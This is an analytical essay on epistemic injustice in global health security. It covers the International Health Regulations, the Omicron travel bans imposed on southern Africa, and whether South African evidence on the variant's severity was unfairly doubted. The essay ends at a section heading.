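# Epistemic injustice in global health security and its lessons for AI risk reporting

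## The rules for reporting outbreaks and the idea of epistemic injustice

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to people as knowers, for instance by unfairly disbelieving them. In the 2020s, global health researchers took up the term from philosophy to describe how their field treats knowledge from poorer countries. Some critics now apply it to global health security, the international cooperation to detect dangerous outbreaks and keep them from spreading. Their best-known case is the travel bans that governments imposed after South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021. The dispute also matters to people who want countries and companies to report AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. States have tried for well over a century to get early warnings of outbreaks from each other.

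### The bargain in the International Health Regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, administers the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules under which states report serious health events. The IHR have 196 countries as parties, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page. Unusually, once WHO's assembly of member states adopts the rules, they bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline. A treaty such as WHO's newer Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, binds a state only after that state ratifies it, as South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries, explains.

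The International Health Regulations (IHR) rest on an exchange in which a state with an outbreak tells the others early and they, in return, keep their restrictions on its travel and trade in proportion to the danger. Bates, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*, trace this exchange to 1851, long before the WHO existed, when governments held the first international sanitary conference to coordinate against cholera while limiting the harm to trade. By the 1990s the IHR covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They did not cover SARS, a new respiratory disease that spread in 2002 and 2003. Forman, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2024), in *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?*, describe how that gap pushed states to complete a slow revision in 2005. Since then, states have had to report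 any event that meets certain criteria, whatever its cause.

Article 6 of the IHR requires a state to assess events on its territory using a decision instrument in an annex. The state then has 24 hours from that assessment to notify the WHO of any event that may amount to a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the system's formal alarm. The instrument consists mainly of four questions: is the impact serious, is the event unusual or unexpected, is it likely to spread across borders, and is it likely to bring travel or trade restrictions? The state must notify if the answer to any two is yes. The fourth question shows that the drafters foresaw that reports would attract restrictions and made that prospect count towards the duty to report.

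The deadline for notification runs from the state's assessment of the event, not from the first case, so a country with slow laboratories can report late and still comply with the law. After the first notice, the state must keep sending the information it has, including laboratory results, case numbers and deaths. If a state does not report an outbreak, the WHO may still learn of it from other sources and, under Articles 9 and 10, ask the state to verify the reports, with a first reply due within 24 hours. Article 11 gives some protection to states that do report, because the WHO generally may not share a notification with other governments until, for example, it has declared a PHEIC or confirmed that the disease has crossed borders. That protection will not last long if a virus spreads quickly, and it does not help a country that announces its findings publicly.

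Other governments' side of the exchange is mostly in Article 43, on "additional health measures", which are measures that go beyond what the WHO recommends. A government may take them on these conditions:

- It must base the decision on scientific principles, on the available evidence of a risk to health, and on any specific WHO guidance. Where the evidence is insufficient, it may use whatever information is available.
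- The measure must not restrict traffic more, or intrude on people more, than reasonably available alternatives that would give the appropriate level of protection.
- If the measure keeps out travellers or goods, or delays them by more than 24 hours, the government must inform the WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons, unless a WHO recommendation already covers the measure.
- It must review the measure within three months.

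So a travel ban can be legal. In *Travel restrictions and variants of concern*, Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2022) sharply criticise the Omicron bans but accept that a government can justify restrictions as a precaution when evolving evidence supports them and nothing less restrictive is feasible. The allowance for insufficient evidence is also widest in the first days after a report, when little is known and governments tend to act.

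A government that ignores the conditions faces few consequences. The WHO can ask it to reconsider, and the affected country can request consultations, which stay confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. The IHR provide for no fines or trade penalties, and *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (Burci, 2026) describes the 2005 text as lacking a compliance mechanism. States that report late benefit from the same gap. Articles 6 and 43, which contain the two halves of the bargain, do not refer to each other, and a country that lost a tourist season because of its last honest report must still make the next one within 24 hours.

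Bates and colleagues write that states have rarely, if ever, upheld the norm, but their examples vary in strength. China was slow to report SARS in 2003, and 110 countries restricted travel in some way at the peak, but the IHR of that time did not cover SARS. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, reports came late because the affected countries lacked surveillance capacity, and some governments then banned travel from African states that had no cases. The clearest breach came during the 2009 influenza pandemic, when Mexico reported promptly and 20 countries banned its pork. Article 43 also permits some restrictions, so not every restriction is a violation. Still, the record indicates that a country deciding whether to report has had little reason to expect other countries to keep their side of the bargain.

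A PHEIC, in the words of the IHR, is an "extraordinary event" that poses a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. The WHO's Director-General decides whether one exists. He or she consults the state where the event is happening and seeks the advice of an Emergency Committee of experts. If the Director-General and the state cannot agree within 48 hours, the procedure goes ahead anyway, which gives the state a voice but no veto. With a PHEIC come temporary recommendations, on travel among other things, which lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. No government has to follow them. No government has to wait for them either, because Article 43 also covers measures against public health risks that fall short of a PHEIC. (Whether Directors-General have sounded the alarm at the right moments is a dispute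 of its own.)

### What the 2024 amendments changed

COVID-19 led to the largest revision of the rules since 2005. The United States started the process in January 2022 with a package of proposals. According to Burci, governments eventually made more than 300 submissions, of which far fewer survived. Member states adopted the result on 1 June 2024, and it took effect on 19 September 2025.

Many of the new provisions concerned organisation and access to medicines. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the ordinary PHEIC, for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or threatens to, and that severely strains health systems and societies. States rejected a proposal to create an early alert for events below the PHEIC threshold. Largely at the urging of developing countries, they added equity and solidarity to the IHR's principles, which already included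 human rights. The WHO is now responsible for helping states obtain vaccines, tests and treatments during an emergency. A new financial mechanism is meant to find money for surveillance and response, but it has no fund of its own.

The negotiators did far less about travel restrictions. They left the conditions in Article 43 unchanged and added only that the Director-General may help arrange consultations between the two states. A new paragraph in Article 18 directs the WHO to consider the movement of health workers and the flow of supplies, but only in its own recommendations, which governments are free to disregard. Forman and colleagues call the amendments vague and conclude that they did little about the most contentious provisions, including travel restrictions. A country that reports an outbreak honestly faces much the same consequences after 2025 as it did in 2021.

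Enforcement also stayed weak. To support implementation, the amendments set up a committee of all states parties, which Burci describes as a place for consultation and mutual learning. The United States and the European Union had wanted something closer to a compliance mechanism, but the model adopted came from the WHO's African region. Rich countries are therefore not solely responsible for the weakness of the rules. A stricter body would presumably have pursued late reports and poor surveillance as well as excessive travel bans.

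The committee held its first meeting from 31 August to 2 September 2026. As the meeting opened, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) criticised its draft terms of reference in *WHO*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network. They argued that the draft gave states no oversight of the WHO itself, and that without such oversight the IHR would remain chiefly an instrument of outbreak surveillance and offer little on access to care. After the Ebola PHEIC of 2026, they wrote, the WHO's secretariat had published nothing on the availability of the medical products needed, although the amended Article 13 obliges the Director-General to assess this and publish the assessment.

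When the amendments took effect, the WHO counted 182 of the 196 parties as bound by them. Eleven states had rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had earlier rejected a change to the timetable, so their starting date was 19 September 2026. Seven of the eleven said they needed parliamentary approval, and Burci expects them to accept the amendments once they have it. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have objected on grounds of sovereignty. The United States has since left the WHO, and the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Constitution of the World Health Organisation* records the end of its membership on 22 January 2026.

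### Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker named the idea and gave it its standard analysis in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. She described two basic kinds, testimonial and hermeneutical.

Testimonial injustice means giving a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants because of prejudice about who they are. Fricker's everyday example is of police who do not believe someone because he is black. The shortfall in credibility is called a credibility deficit. Fricker does not count it as testimonial injustice if it comes from an honest mistake, such as relying on misleading but respectable information about the speaker's record. But a hearer can commit testimonial injustice without meaning any harm, because people can be prejudiced without knowing it. Prejudice in Fricker's sense is a judgement that resists contrary evidence because the person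 has some emotional investment in it.

People suffer hermeneutical injustice when they struggle to make their experience understood because their group had too little part in shaping shared concepts. Fricker takes her main example from the United States in the 1970s. Carmita Wood, an office worker at Cornell University, left her job because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no accepted name for what had driven her out, gave "personal reasons", and lost her claim. Wood and other women later settled on the term "sexual harassment". This kind of injustice can happen even if no official is prejudiced, because it comes from a gap in the shared concepts, to which women had contributed much less than men. Fricker again distinguishes injustice from bad luck. A patient whose disease medicine does not yet understand also cannot explain what is wrong,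 but that alone does not make the patient a victim of injustice.

### From academic research to health security

Bhakuni and Abimbola (2021) brought the idea into global health with *Epistemic injustice in academic global health*, a short article in *The Lancet Global Health*. They examined research practice, including who gets to be an author, how foreign and local scientists work together, what editors accept, and who picks the questions. They named two forms of wrong, credibility deficit and interpretive marginalisation. Credibility deficit is close to Fricker's testimonial injustice. An example would be a local researcher whose findings count only once a foreign colleague has signed them. Interpretive marginalisation is close to her hermeneutical injustice, and occurs when people's own ways of making sense of their situation are left out of the accepted account. Bhakuni and Abimbola trace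 both to structural exclusion more than to the attitudes of particular hearers. They also hold that people can be wronged as an audience, as well as a source, when research about them is not written for them.

Abimbola then extended the argument to governance in an essay for the University of Oslo, which considers three meanings of "global health governance". The first is the bodies that run health affairs in a globalised world, including the WHO, funders and journals. He argues that they have inherited colonial habits and treat Western knowledge as the default. The second is the influence of institutions outside health. His example is academic publishing, which he says raises the cost of starting local journals and brands them as predatory. The third is the arrangements needed to reach health goals. He wants these to treat every person and group equally as knowers.

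Abimbola's definition is wider than Fricker's because it does not mention prejudice. It covers any case in which knowledge held by marginalised groups systematically receives less credibility, or in which their ways of interpreting the world go unrecognised. A lasting pattern of disbelief with innocent causes could therefore be an injustice under his definition but only an error under Fricker's. His examples come from publishing and research, and he does not discuss the IHR or travel bans in the essay.

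Critics of global health security argue that the system depends on poorer countries to find and report outbreaks, gives too little weight to what their scientists and officials conclude, and lets richer countries punish them for reporting openly. They add that richer countries largely decide what counts as an emergency and as being prepared for one.

Parts of this charge appear in work that never uses Fricker's vocabulary. Meier and colleagues object that governments disregarded WHO guidance and restricted travel as soon as South Africa had transparently reported Omicron, but their objection is about law and evidence. Bates and colleagues describe an expectation in the literature that the reporting states will often be poor and formerly colonised, and the restricting states rich and often former imperial powers. Their data on border testing in eight countries were not collected to test that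 expectation. It is also unclear who the injured knower is. Fricker wrote about individuals, whereas in an outbreak scientists give the testimony, a government passes it on, and hotel workers and stranded travellers may bear most of the loss.

Critics sometimes refer to "low-income countries" here, which is imprecise because the World Bank classes South Africa as an upper-middle-income country. Meier and colleagues use "low- and middle-income countries", which includes South Africa along with states as different in wealth and laboratory capacity as Brazil and Burundi.

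## What South Africa reported about Omicron and how governments responded

Omicron was the second coronavirus variant that led other countries to restrict travel from South Africa after its scientists reported it. The first was Beta, which they publicly identified in December 2020. The British government banned flights from South Africa on 24 December and kept restrictions in place for 291 days, until October 2021. By then Beta had reached more than 140 countries, including Britain. South Africa announced Omicron about six weeks after travel between the two countries reopened.

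### From the first samples to the travel bans

In mid-November 2021, COVID-19 cases began to rise quickly in Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg and Pretoria. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) reports that laboratories noticed a widely used test was failing to detect one of its target genes in a growing share of positive samples. The Alpha variant had caused the same failure a year earlier, but Alpha was rare in South Africa, so scientists prioritised these samples for genetic sequencing. The first eight results came back on 19 November, and all eight belonged to a lineage nobody had described. Further sequencing found it in 29 of 32 routine samples from several parts of Gauteng.

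Scientists in Botswana found the same variant independently. During routine weekly surveillance, they sequenced samples taken on 11 November from four foreign visitors on a diplomatic mission. They saw an unusual set of mutations and told their health ministry on 22 November. The next day they uploaded the sequences to GISAID, the international database for virus genomes. Hong Kong found the variant in a traveller from South Africa at almost the same time.

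South Africa reported the variant to the WHO on 24 November, and its scientists announced it publicly on 25 November. On 26 November the WHO named it Omicron and classed it as a variant of concern, its category for the most worrying forms of the virus. The WHO's regional office for Africa said South Africa had followed the IHR.

In *Will whoever identifies the next COVID-19 variant be punished for it?* (Green, 2022), Richard Lessells, an infectious disease physician at the University of KwaZulu-Natal and a member of the team, said the scientists knew that the government would share the finding openly and that "we would probably see travel bans being implemented". They reported the finding anyway because they thought giving other countries a head start mattered more.

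Britain acted on the evening of the announcement. The UK government's *6 African countries added to red list to protect public health* named South Africa, Botswana, Lesotho, Eswatini, Zimbabwe and Namibia. The government banned passenger flights only from midday on Friday 26 November until 4 a.m. on Sunday, though people usually call the whole measure a flight ban. The restrictions on travellers lasted longer. England refused entry to anyone who had been in any of the six countries in the previous ten days, unless they lived in the UK or Ireland. From Sunday, returning residents had to pay for ten days in a quarantine hotel. Britain confirmed its first cases on 27 November and added Angola, Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia to the list. It later added Nigeria, bringing the total to eleven countries.

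The United States announced its ban on 26 November. From 29 November, the White House's *A Proclamation on Suspension of Entry as Immigrants and Nonimmigrants* (2021) barred entry to most foreigners who had been in any of eight southern African countries in the previous 14 days. It exempted American citizens, permanent residents and many of their close relatives. The Netherlands stopped direct flights from South Africa on 26 November, Israel also acted quickly, and the European Union restricted travel from eight countries in the region. By 28 November, 56 countries had introduced travel measures against Omicron, according to a WHO count that the Selangor Journal reported.

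The WHO objected to the travel bans, advising that blanket bans "will not prevent the international spread" and that they burden lives and livelihoods. IATA (2021), the airlines' trade association, quoted this advice when it called on governments to lift the bans. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's Director-General, found it understandable that countries wanted to protect their citizens, but he called it "deeply concerning" that Botswana and South Africa were "being penalized by others for doing the right thing", as UN News' *COVID-19* reported on 30 November.

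In a statement urging open borders, the WHO's Africa office accepted that travel restrictions might slightly reduce the spread of the virus. A WHO spokesperson then made an exception to the advice against blanket bans for countries whose health systems could not withstand a surge, according to UN News' *Omicron* (2021). Britain and the United States did not invoke that exception when they announced their bans.

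Britain took all eleven countries off its list on 15 December. President Biden signed the order ending the American ban on 28 December, effective 31 December. By then Omicron caused the vast majority of new cases in the United States, according to CBS News' *Biden lifts Omicron-related travel restrictions on 8 southern African countries*. The European Union lifted its ban in the second week of January 2022. The three bans ended on different dates, although the governments had much the same evidence about where the virus was.

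### What the bans cost southern Africa

The most detailed early figures come from the Federated Hospitality Association of Southern Africa and the Southern Africa Tourism Services Association, which, one day after Britain's decision, surveyed members that served foreign visitors. The 603 businesses that answered had lost an average of 2,506 bookings each in the first 48 hours, or about 1.5 million in total, for trips over the following four months. A smaller group of 390 put their lost revenue at 940 million rand, then about £43 million.

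These numbers show a sharp and immediate shock, but they are weak evidence of its final size. The trade bodies had an interest in a high figure, and the worst-hit businesses had the most reason to answer. A hotel, a tour operator and a car hire firm may all have counted the same cancelled holiday. The survey also could not show how many tourists would have stayed away because of the new variant even if borders had stayed open. Others could not check the methods, because the figures reached the public through an appeal to lift the ban, in which a group of South African scientists cited them as a personal communication, rather than through a published survey.

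A later estimate put South Africa's direct losses from the restrictions at $600 million, roughly ten times what the 390 businesses reported. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, since the survey covered two days and part of one industry, while the restrictions lasted for weeks. Before that winter's pandemic measures, tourism brought the country about 82 billion rand a year and supported an estimated 1.5 million jobs and livelihoods. British visitors accounted for the largest share of the income.

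The bans also hindered research on Omicron in the place with the most cases to study, although some of the governments that imposed them had said they needed time to study the variant. Popular Science's *Flight bans won't stop Omicron* reported that Tulio de Oliveira, who directs a South African centre for epidemic response and helped to identify Omicron, wrote that scientists were starting to run out of laboratory supplies because of the bans. Britain had exempted cargo flights without passengers, but a lot of air freight travels in the holds of passenger planes, and foreign airlines operated almost all long-haul flights to southern Africa.

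### Why governments said they acted

Britain restricted travel mainly because it was unsure how well vaccines would work against Omicron. The government said the variant had many mutations in the spike protein, which most COVID-19 vaccines train the body to recognise. It said these mutations might change how the virus responded to vaccines and treatments and how easily it spread, and that more investigation was needed. Sajid Javid, the health secretary, said early signs suggested that Omicron might spread more easily than Delta, then the dominant variant, and that existing vaccines might work less well against it, according to AOL's *Six countries added to red list as UK sounds alarm*. The Welsh health minister, Morgan (2021), said the reason for the ban was that Omicron might escape vaccine protection.

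The fear was reasonable. Viana and colleagues counted more than 30 mutations in Omicron's spike protein, and later work confirmed that antibodies from vaccination or earlier infection were much less effective at blocking it. How severe the illness was is a separate dispute, which began with the first reports from South African doctors. Governments also could not wait for certainty, because infections were doubling every few days and laboratory results on vaccines would take weeks. By then, a ban would have been too late to do any good.

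The American proclamation drew on evidence from South Africa and the WHO, citing a higher risk of reinfection and rising cases in almost every South African province. It explained that the ban included countries that had found no Omicron because people often crossed borders in the region and most of its countries did little sequencing, so the lack of a detected case was weak evidence that the virus was absent. Every later case that Botswana confirmed during that first week had a travel link to South Africa or was a contact of someone who did, which gives this argument some support. The WHO's Africa office objected that only two of the countries under flight bans had detected the variant, while countries in other regions had also reported cases. The argument about hidden spread applied to those regions too, which is part of a wider complaint about which countries the bans singled out.

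Both governments also said their travel restrictions gave them more time. American officials repeatedly defended the ban by saying it gave the country longer to understand the variant, CNN (2021) reported. In the UK government's *11 countries removed from the UK's red list* (2021), ministers said the list had "served its purpose in delaying the spread" while the country learned about Omicron and prepared, but they did not say how long the delay had been. They linked the delay to boosters, which they were offering before the New Year to every adult who had received a second dose at least three months earlier.

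### Whether the bans slowed Omicron

Omicron had already spread well beyond southern Africa when the bans began. Within two days of South Africa's announcement, Belgium had found it in a woman who had returned from Egypt via Turkey and had no known contact with anyone from southern Africa. Twenty-five countries had reported cases by 2 December, and Viana and colleagues counted 87 by 16 December. Part of the rise reflects more searching, because some countries began looking for the variant only after the announcement.

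Genetic evidence gives a better idea of when Omicron arrived in England. As a virus spreads it picks up small mutations, so researchers can build a family tree from many samples and estimate when each branch entered a country. Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023) did this for England in *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, using 115,622 genomes from around the world. They identified at least 6,455 separate introductions, most of which led to no observed spread. The eight largest family groups accounted for more than 60% of the English genomes. Six of the eight had probably arrived before the restrictions of 26 November, and three may have arrived before 15 November, when a private laboratory in South Africa noticed the first odd test results. If so, a ban imposed in response to a report would have been too late to stop those three.

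Early arrivals mattered so much because each had longer to multiply. Tsui and colleagues estimate that 399 of the introductions that went on to spread took place before Britain lifted its restrictions on 15 December. These were about 6% of all introductions but led to about 80% of the Omicron infections reported in England up to the end of January. Only 29 of them came before the restrictions began. The other 370 arrived while the restrictions were in force, many from countries the restrictions did not cover.

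The dates are uncertain. If several infected travellers brought in nearly identical viruses, the method can count them as a single, earlier arrival, which would make Omicron look better established in England than it was. Tsui and colleagues say they did not design the work to measure how much the restrictions reduced infections. They found some sign that arrivals increased between the first report and the start of the restrictions, and note that earlier in the pandemic people had rushed to travel before restrictions began.

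A simple calculation shows how much delay to expect. If a ban removes a fraction *f* of the infected arrivals that would have started an outbreak, and nothing else changes, it delays the outbreak by

*delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − f))*

where *T* is the time in which infections double. Viana and colleagues put the doubling time in South Africa and Botswana at about 3.9 days in one of their estimates. At that rate, keeping out nine in ten infected arrivals from the very start would delay the outbreak by about 13 days. Keeping out half would delay it by about four. Suppose now that the people who arrived before a ban would have caused half of the outbreak by themselves. Then even a ban that stopped every later infected traveller, from every country, would gain only those same four days. The British and American bans had no chance of being that complete, because they let residents return and left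 most other routes open.

Those other routes soon became the main ones. Tegally, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Dispersal patterns and influence of air travel during the global expansion*, reconstructed the worldwide spread of each major variant using about 20,000 genomes per variant and air passenger data. They estimate that South Africa was the source of fewer than 1% of international introductions of BA.1, the first main form of Omicron, and fewer than 2% of those of BA.2, the second. Their estimate for Beta was 37%. They also found that more than 30 other countries were already exporting BA.1 by the time of the travel restrictions.

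The 1% figure is easy to overstate as evidence against the bans. It covers the period up to March 2022, and most of the introductions it counts came after Omicron had caused huge waves in Europe and North America. It is therefore weak evidence about late November, when South Africa was still the main source of Omicron arrivals in England. A ban that worked would also have lowered South Africa's share. Tegally and colleagues date the restrictions to December, but the first began on 26 November, so fewer than 30 countries may have been exporting the virus on the day Britain acted. The group includes Lessells and de Oliveira, whose own country had faced the restrictions. The work on England shares several authors with theirs, but it used a different set of genomes and a separate check against travellers' test results.

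Tegally and colleagues also compared the strictness of countries' travel controls with the number of times each variant spread abroad. Stricter controls generally went with fewer exports of Beta, Gamma and Delta. For Omicron they found no statistically significant effect, and they suggest this was probably because it was circulating worldwide before the bans took hold. The bans could still have delayed its spread by a few days, which would be hard to see in data of this kind.

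Computer models support this. *Are Travel Bans the Answer to Stopping the Spread of COVID-19 Variants?* (2021) simulated a new variant spreading across Europe. Even drastic, coordinated bans by many countries delayed the peak by a few weeks at most, and they failed once the virus was circulating inside a country or in places the bans didn't cover. *Optimizing Global Genomic Surveillance for Early Detection of Emerging SARS-CoV-2 Variants* (2025) used simulations fitted to Omicron's actual spread through 29 regions. In these simulations, the variant spread from South Africa early on, but the United Arab Emirates and Europe soon became sources too, and North America and Asia were major sources by the third and fourth weeks.

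Travel bans have done better against other variants. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* estimates that Canada's targeted restrictions may have prevented about 970,000 diagnosed cases and 560 deaths across all variants, although the number of cases could plausibly be as low as about 320,000. Suspending flights from India during the spread of Delta accounts for more than 700,000 of the 970,000 cases. The estimate assumes that the infected travellers Canada kept out would have spread the virus much as those who got in did. If it is even roughly right, it is wrong to claim that travel bans never work.

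Omicron was much harder to contain with targeted travel bans than Delta had been, because it spread faster and about 60 million people a month were flying when it emerged, three times as many as a year earlier. A targeted ban works best when most infected travellers come from one country and the virus has not yet taken hold elsewhere. On 25 November, governments could reasonably hope that these conditions held, since nearly all of the few known cases had links to southern Africa. They had reason to doubt it almost immediately, after the Belgian case, and more evidence against it emerged over the following week.

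The bans probably delayed Omicron by a few days in some countries, and perhaps by longer in places with few other links to infected regions. A few days can help if a government uses them to vaccinate people. In England, however, the faster booster programme was not under way until mid-December, when the travel restrictions were about to end, so most of the benefit would have had to come from extra vaccination time at the end of the delay. No study has yet shown how many infections or deaths the British or American ban prevented.

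The case for the bans was therefore much stronger on the first evening than three weeks later. When Britain dropped its list, it said Omicron was spreading within the country and the restrictions were "no longer proportionate", which is close to the test in Article 43 of the IHR. The same reasoning applied wherever Omicron was spreading locally. The United States nevertheless kept its ban for another 16 days, and the European Union kept its restrictions for about four more weeks.

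## Testimonial injustice and the doubts about South African evidence

Britain barred most travellers from South Africa within days of the Omicron announcement because ministers believed what South African scientists had reported. This complicates the argument that those scientists suffered testimonial injustice. But the scientists made several claims in those weeks, and foreign governments treated some very differently from others.

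### Three premises

To show testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, a critic needs three premises, any of which can fail while the others hold.

1. *The hearer believed less than the evidence warranted.* The standard is the evidence at the time. If a doubted claim later turns out to be true, that does not prove that the doubt was unreasonable.
2. *Prejudice about the speaker's identity caused the shortfall.* People can lack credibility for good reasons, and *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* gives the example of a known liar. A useful test is whether the hearer would have doubted the same evidence from somebody else. An official who distrusts every three-week-old set of hospital figures, including Danish ones, may be too cautious but is not prejudiced against South Africans.
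3. *The shortfall wronged the speaker.* For Fricker this follows fairly directly from the first two, since being disbelieved out of prejudice is itself a wrong to someone as a knower, even if nothing else is lost.

A country can be wronged even when it is fully believed. If everyone accepts its report and then cancels trips there, it can complain of a broken bargain, and perhaps of a serious injustice, but not of a credibility deficit. Abimbola's wider definition drops the second premise but keeps the first, so a critic who uses it must still show that people believed less than they should have.

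### Four claims and how governments received them

Governments and the WHO immediately believed the first claim, that a new and worrying variant existed. Accepting it took little trust, because any competent laboratory could examine the mutations in the genomes that Botswana's scientists had made public.

The second claim was that nobody knew where Omicron had come from. Meyer (2022), in *Leading South African COVID scientist accuses West of racism*, reports that Botswana's president said the foreign diplomats in whom his country first found the variant had come from Europe. Governments mostly ignored the point. They did not strictly need it, since a travel ban depends on where infected travellers are now, not on where the virus evolved. There was also evidence of early spread in the region. Wolter, Jassat and colleagues (2022), in *Early assessment of the clinical severity of the SARS-CoV-2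 omicron variant*, found that the test failure that signalled Omicron began to rise in Gauteng in the week of 24 October, a month before the announcement. This made southern Africa a reasonable place to worry about, though it does not settle the origin. Ignoring testimony can also be an injustice if the reason is a stereotype. The choice of which countries to ban is better evidence of whether a stereotype was the reason than anything officials said about origins.

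The third claim, that Omicron caused milder illness, met open doubt.

The fourth claim was that travel bans would not help. Governments imposed them anyway, and Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, accused northern countries of deciding to "punish the excellence from Africa". But those governments also went against the WHO, which had given much the same advice, so the nationality of the South African speakers is unlikely to be the main explanation. The claim also combines a forecast with a value judgement. A minister could believe that a ban would gain only a few days and still want those days, perhaps selfishly, particularly when hotel workers in another country would bear the losses.

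The bans are therefore poor evidence of a credibility deficit. They show that governments believed the first claim, but governments could have imposed them while holding almost any view of the other three. If South African scientists suffered testimonial injustice over Omicron, the dispute about severity is the place to look for it.

### Good news from South African hospitals

In the BBC's January 2022 article *Was South Africa ignored over mild Omicron evidence?*, Shabir Madhi, a vaccine scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, said rich countries seemed "much more able to absorb bad news" from countries like South Africa, while good news met "a whole lot of scepticism". He called this racism. Salim Karim, who had led the South African government's COVID advisory committee, agreed that foreigners had questioned whether the country's research was rigorous enough,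 but conceded that Omicron's many mutations may have made scientists unusually cautious.

Madhi's comparison is helpful because the speakers and the audience stay the same and only the message changes. If foreign officials had simply thought South African scientists incompetent, they would have doubted the variant as well, so general contempt for South African science does not explain their reaction. A narrower prejudice might, since someone who thinks of Africa as a place that diseases come from will find bad news from there plausible and good news surprising. But the two messages also differed in ways unrelated to Africa. A laboratory can check a genome quickly, whereas judging severity means following patients for weeks, and wrongly believing good news may have worse consequences for a government than wrongly believing bad news. The asymmetry alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

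The first detailed hospital figures came from a hospital complex in Pretoria, in the Tshwane district, where Omicron was spreading fastest. Fareed Abdullah, a doctor there, reported them in early December in the South African Medical Research Council's *Tshwane District Omicron Variant Patient Profile* (2021). Of the 42 patients on the COVID wards on 2 December, about two-thirds were breathing without extra oxygen, whereas nearly every patient on those wards had needed it in all three earlier waves. Only nine of the 42 had COVID pneumonia. Most of the others had been admitted for another reason and tested positive because the hospital tested every patient on admission. Of the 166 people admitted between 14 and 29 November, ten died, or about 6%, compared with 17% over the previous 18 months. The average stay fell from 8.5 days to 2.8.

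Abdullah cautioned that the figures covered two weeks, that deaths might still rise, and that four-fifths of the patients were under 50. He suggested that vaccination, which was more common among older people, might explain the change in patients' ages. The hospital's test could not identify the variant, so he had to assume that the infections were Omicron. The drop in length of stay is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody admitted in the previous two weeks could yet have had a long stay.

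By mid-December a South African analysis of the first three weeks of the surge had found that adults with Omicron were 29% less likely to need hospital care than adults with earlier variants. On 14 December Angelique Coetzee, who chaired the South African Medical Association, told British MPs that most patients had mild illness. The next day Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said there was a danger that people had "over-interpreted" the South African data to mean that Omicron was not a problem (Fox, 2021, *Chris Whitty warns against over-interpreting early Omicron data*). Whitty allowed that the disease might be slightly milder. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, went further, calling the idea of a milder virus "something we need to set on one side" (quoted in a Telegraph article republished by Medical Brief). Even this remark is ambiguous, since he may have thought the idea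 was false or may not have wanted people to relax.

### Innocent reasons for doubt

One reason given for doubting the South African evidence was that South Africans are on average 17 years younger than people in Britain, and young people are less likely to become seriously ill with COVID-19. Madhi replied that South Africans are also less healthy, with more HIV and obesity. The BBC put South Africa's rate of excess deaths during the pandemic at more than double Britain's, but noted that nobody had confirmed the South African figure as a measure of COVID-19's toll. The South African claim, however, compared Omicron with earlier waves in the same country, whose population was just as young when Delta arrived. The country's age therefore cannot explain a fall in severity from one wave to the next. A change in who caught the virus could, but later studies adjusted for that and still found a large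 fall. The age difference was a fair reason to doubt that Britain would see equally low numbers, but it gave little reason to doubt that Omicron was milder than Delta in South Africa.

*The delay before deaths.* People die of COVID-19 weeks after catching it, and in a fast-growing outbreak most cases are recent, so the death rate at first looks too low. Abdullah raised this objection himself, and it was a good one in early December, but it soon weakened. Wolter and colleagues used hospital records as of 21 December for patients diagnosed up to the end of November, which gave at least three weeks of follow-up. In South African hospitals, half of COVID-19 patients had died or gone home within six days of admission.

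The strongest objection concerned earlier infections. By late 2021 most South Africans had already had the virus, and people with some immunity tend to become less ill. Omicron was also better than Delta at infecting people who already had antibodies, so the average Omicron patient would have more protection than the average Delta patient. Omicron would therefore look milder in the hospital figures even if the two variants were equally dangerous to someone with no immunity.

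Madhi's own research supports this objection. In *South African Population Immunity and Severe Covid-19 with Omicron Variant* (2022), Madhi, Kwatra and colleagues reported antibodies in 73% of the 7,010 people they tested in Gauteng, mostly before the Omicron wave, and in 68% of those who had never been vaccinated. The Omicron wave then accounted for only 3.9% of the province's recorded COVID-19 deaths up to mid-January, against 49.3% for the Delta wave. The researchers attributed the gap between infections and deaths mainly to immunity from past infection and vaccination, and added that Omicron might also be less potent. Whitty had given the same explanation on 15 December, when he called South Africa's lower admission rate "unsurprising". South Africa's health minister, Joe Phaahla, also said immunity might explain the mild illness, as CIDRAP's *Uncertainty swirls around Omicron COVID-19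 severity* reported in mid-December.

*Unequal costs of error.* Whitty pointed out that if the risk of hospital admission halves while cases double every two days, hospitals are back where they started after two days. The formula for the delay from a travel ban works here too. If Omicron carries a fraction *r* of Delta's risk of admission and cases double every *T* days, the lower risk puts off a given number of daily admissions by

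*delay = T × log₂(1 / r)*

With *T* at two days and *r* at 0.41, the figure a large English study later found, the delay is about two and a half days. Lower severity still reduces the total number of patients by the same fraction, so it matters a great deal over a whole wave, but it helps hospitals much less in the first weeks. A government could therefore accept the South African claim in full and still prepare for the worst.

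### Whether British officials applied a different standard

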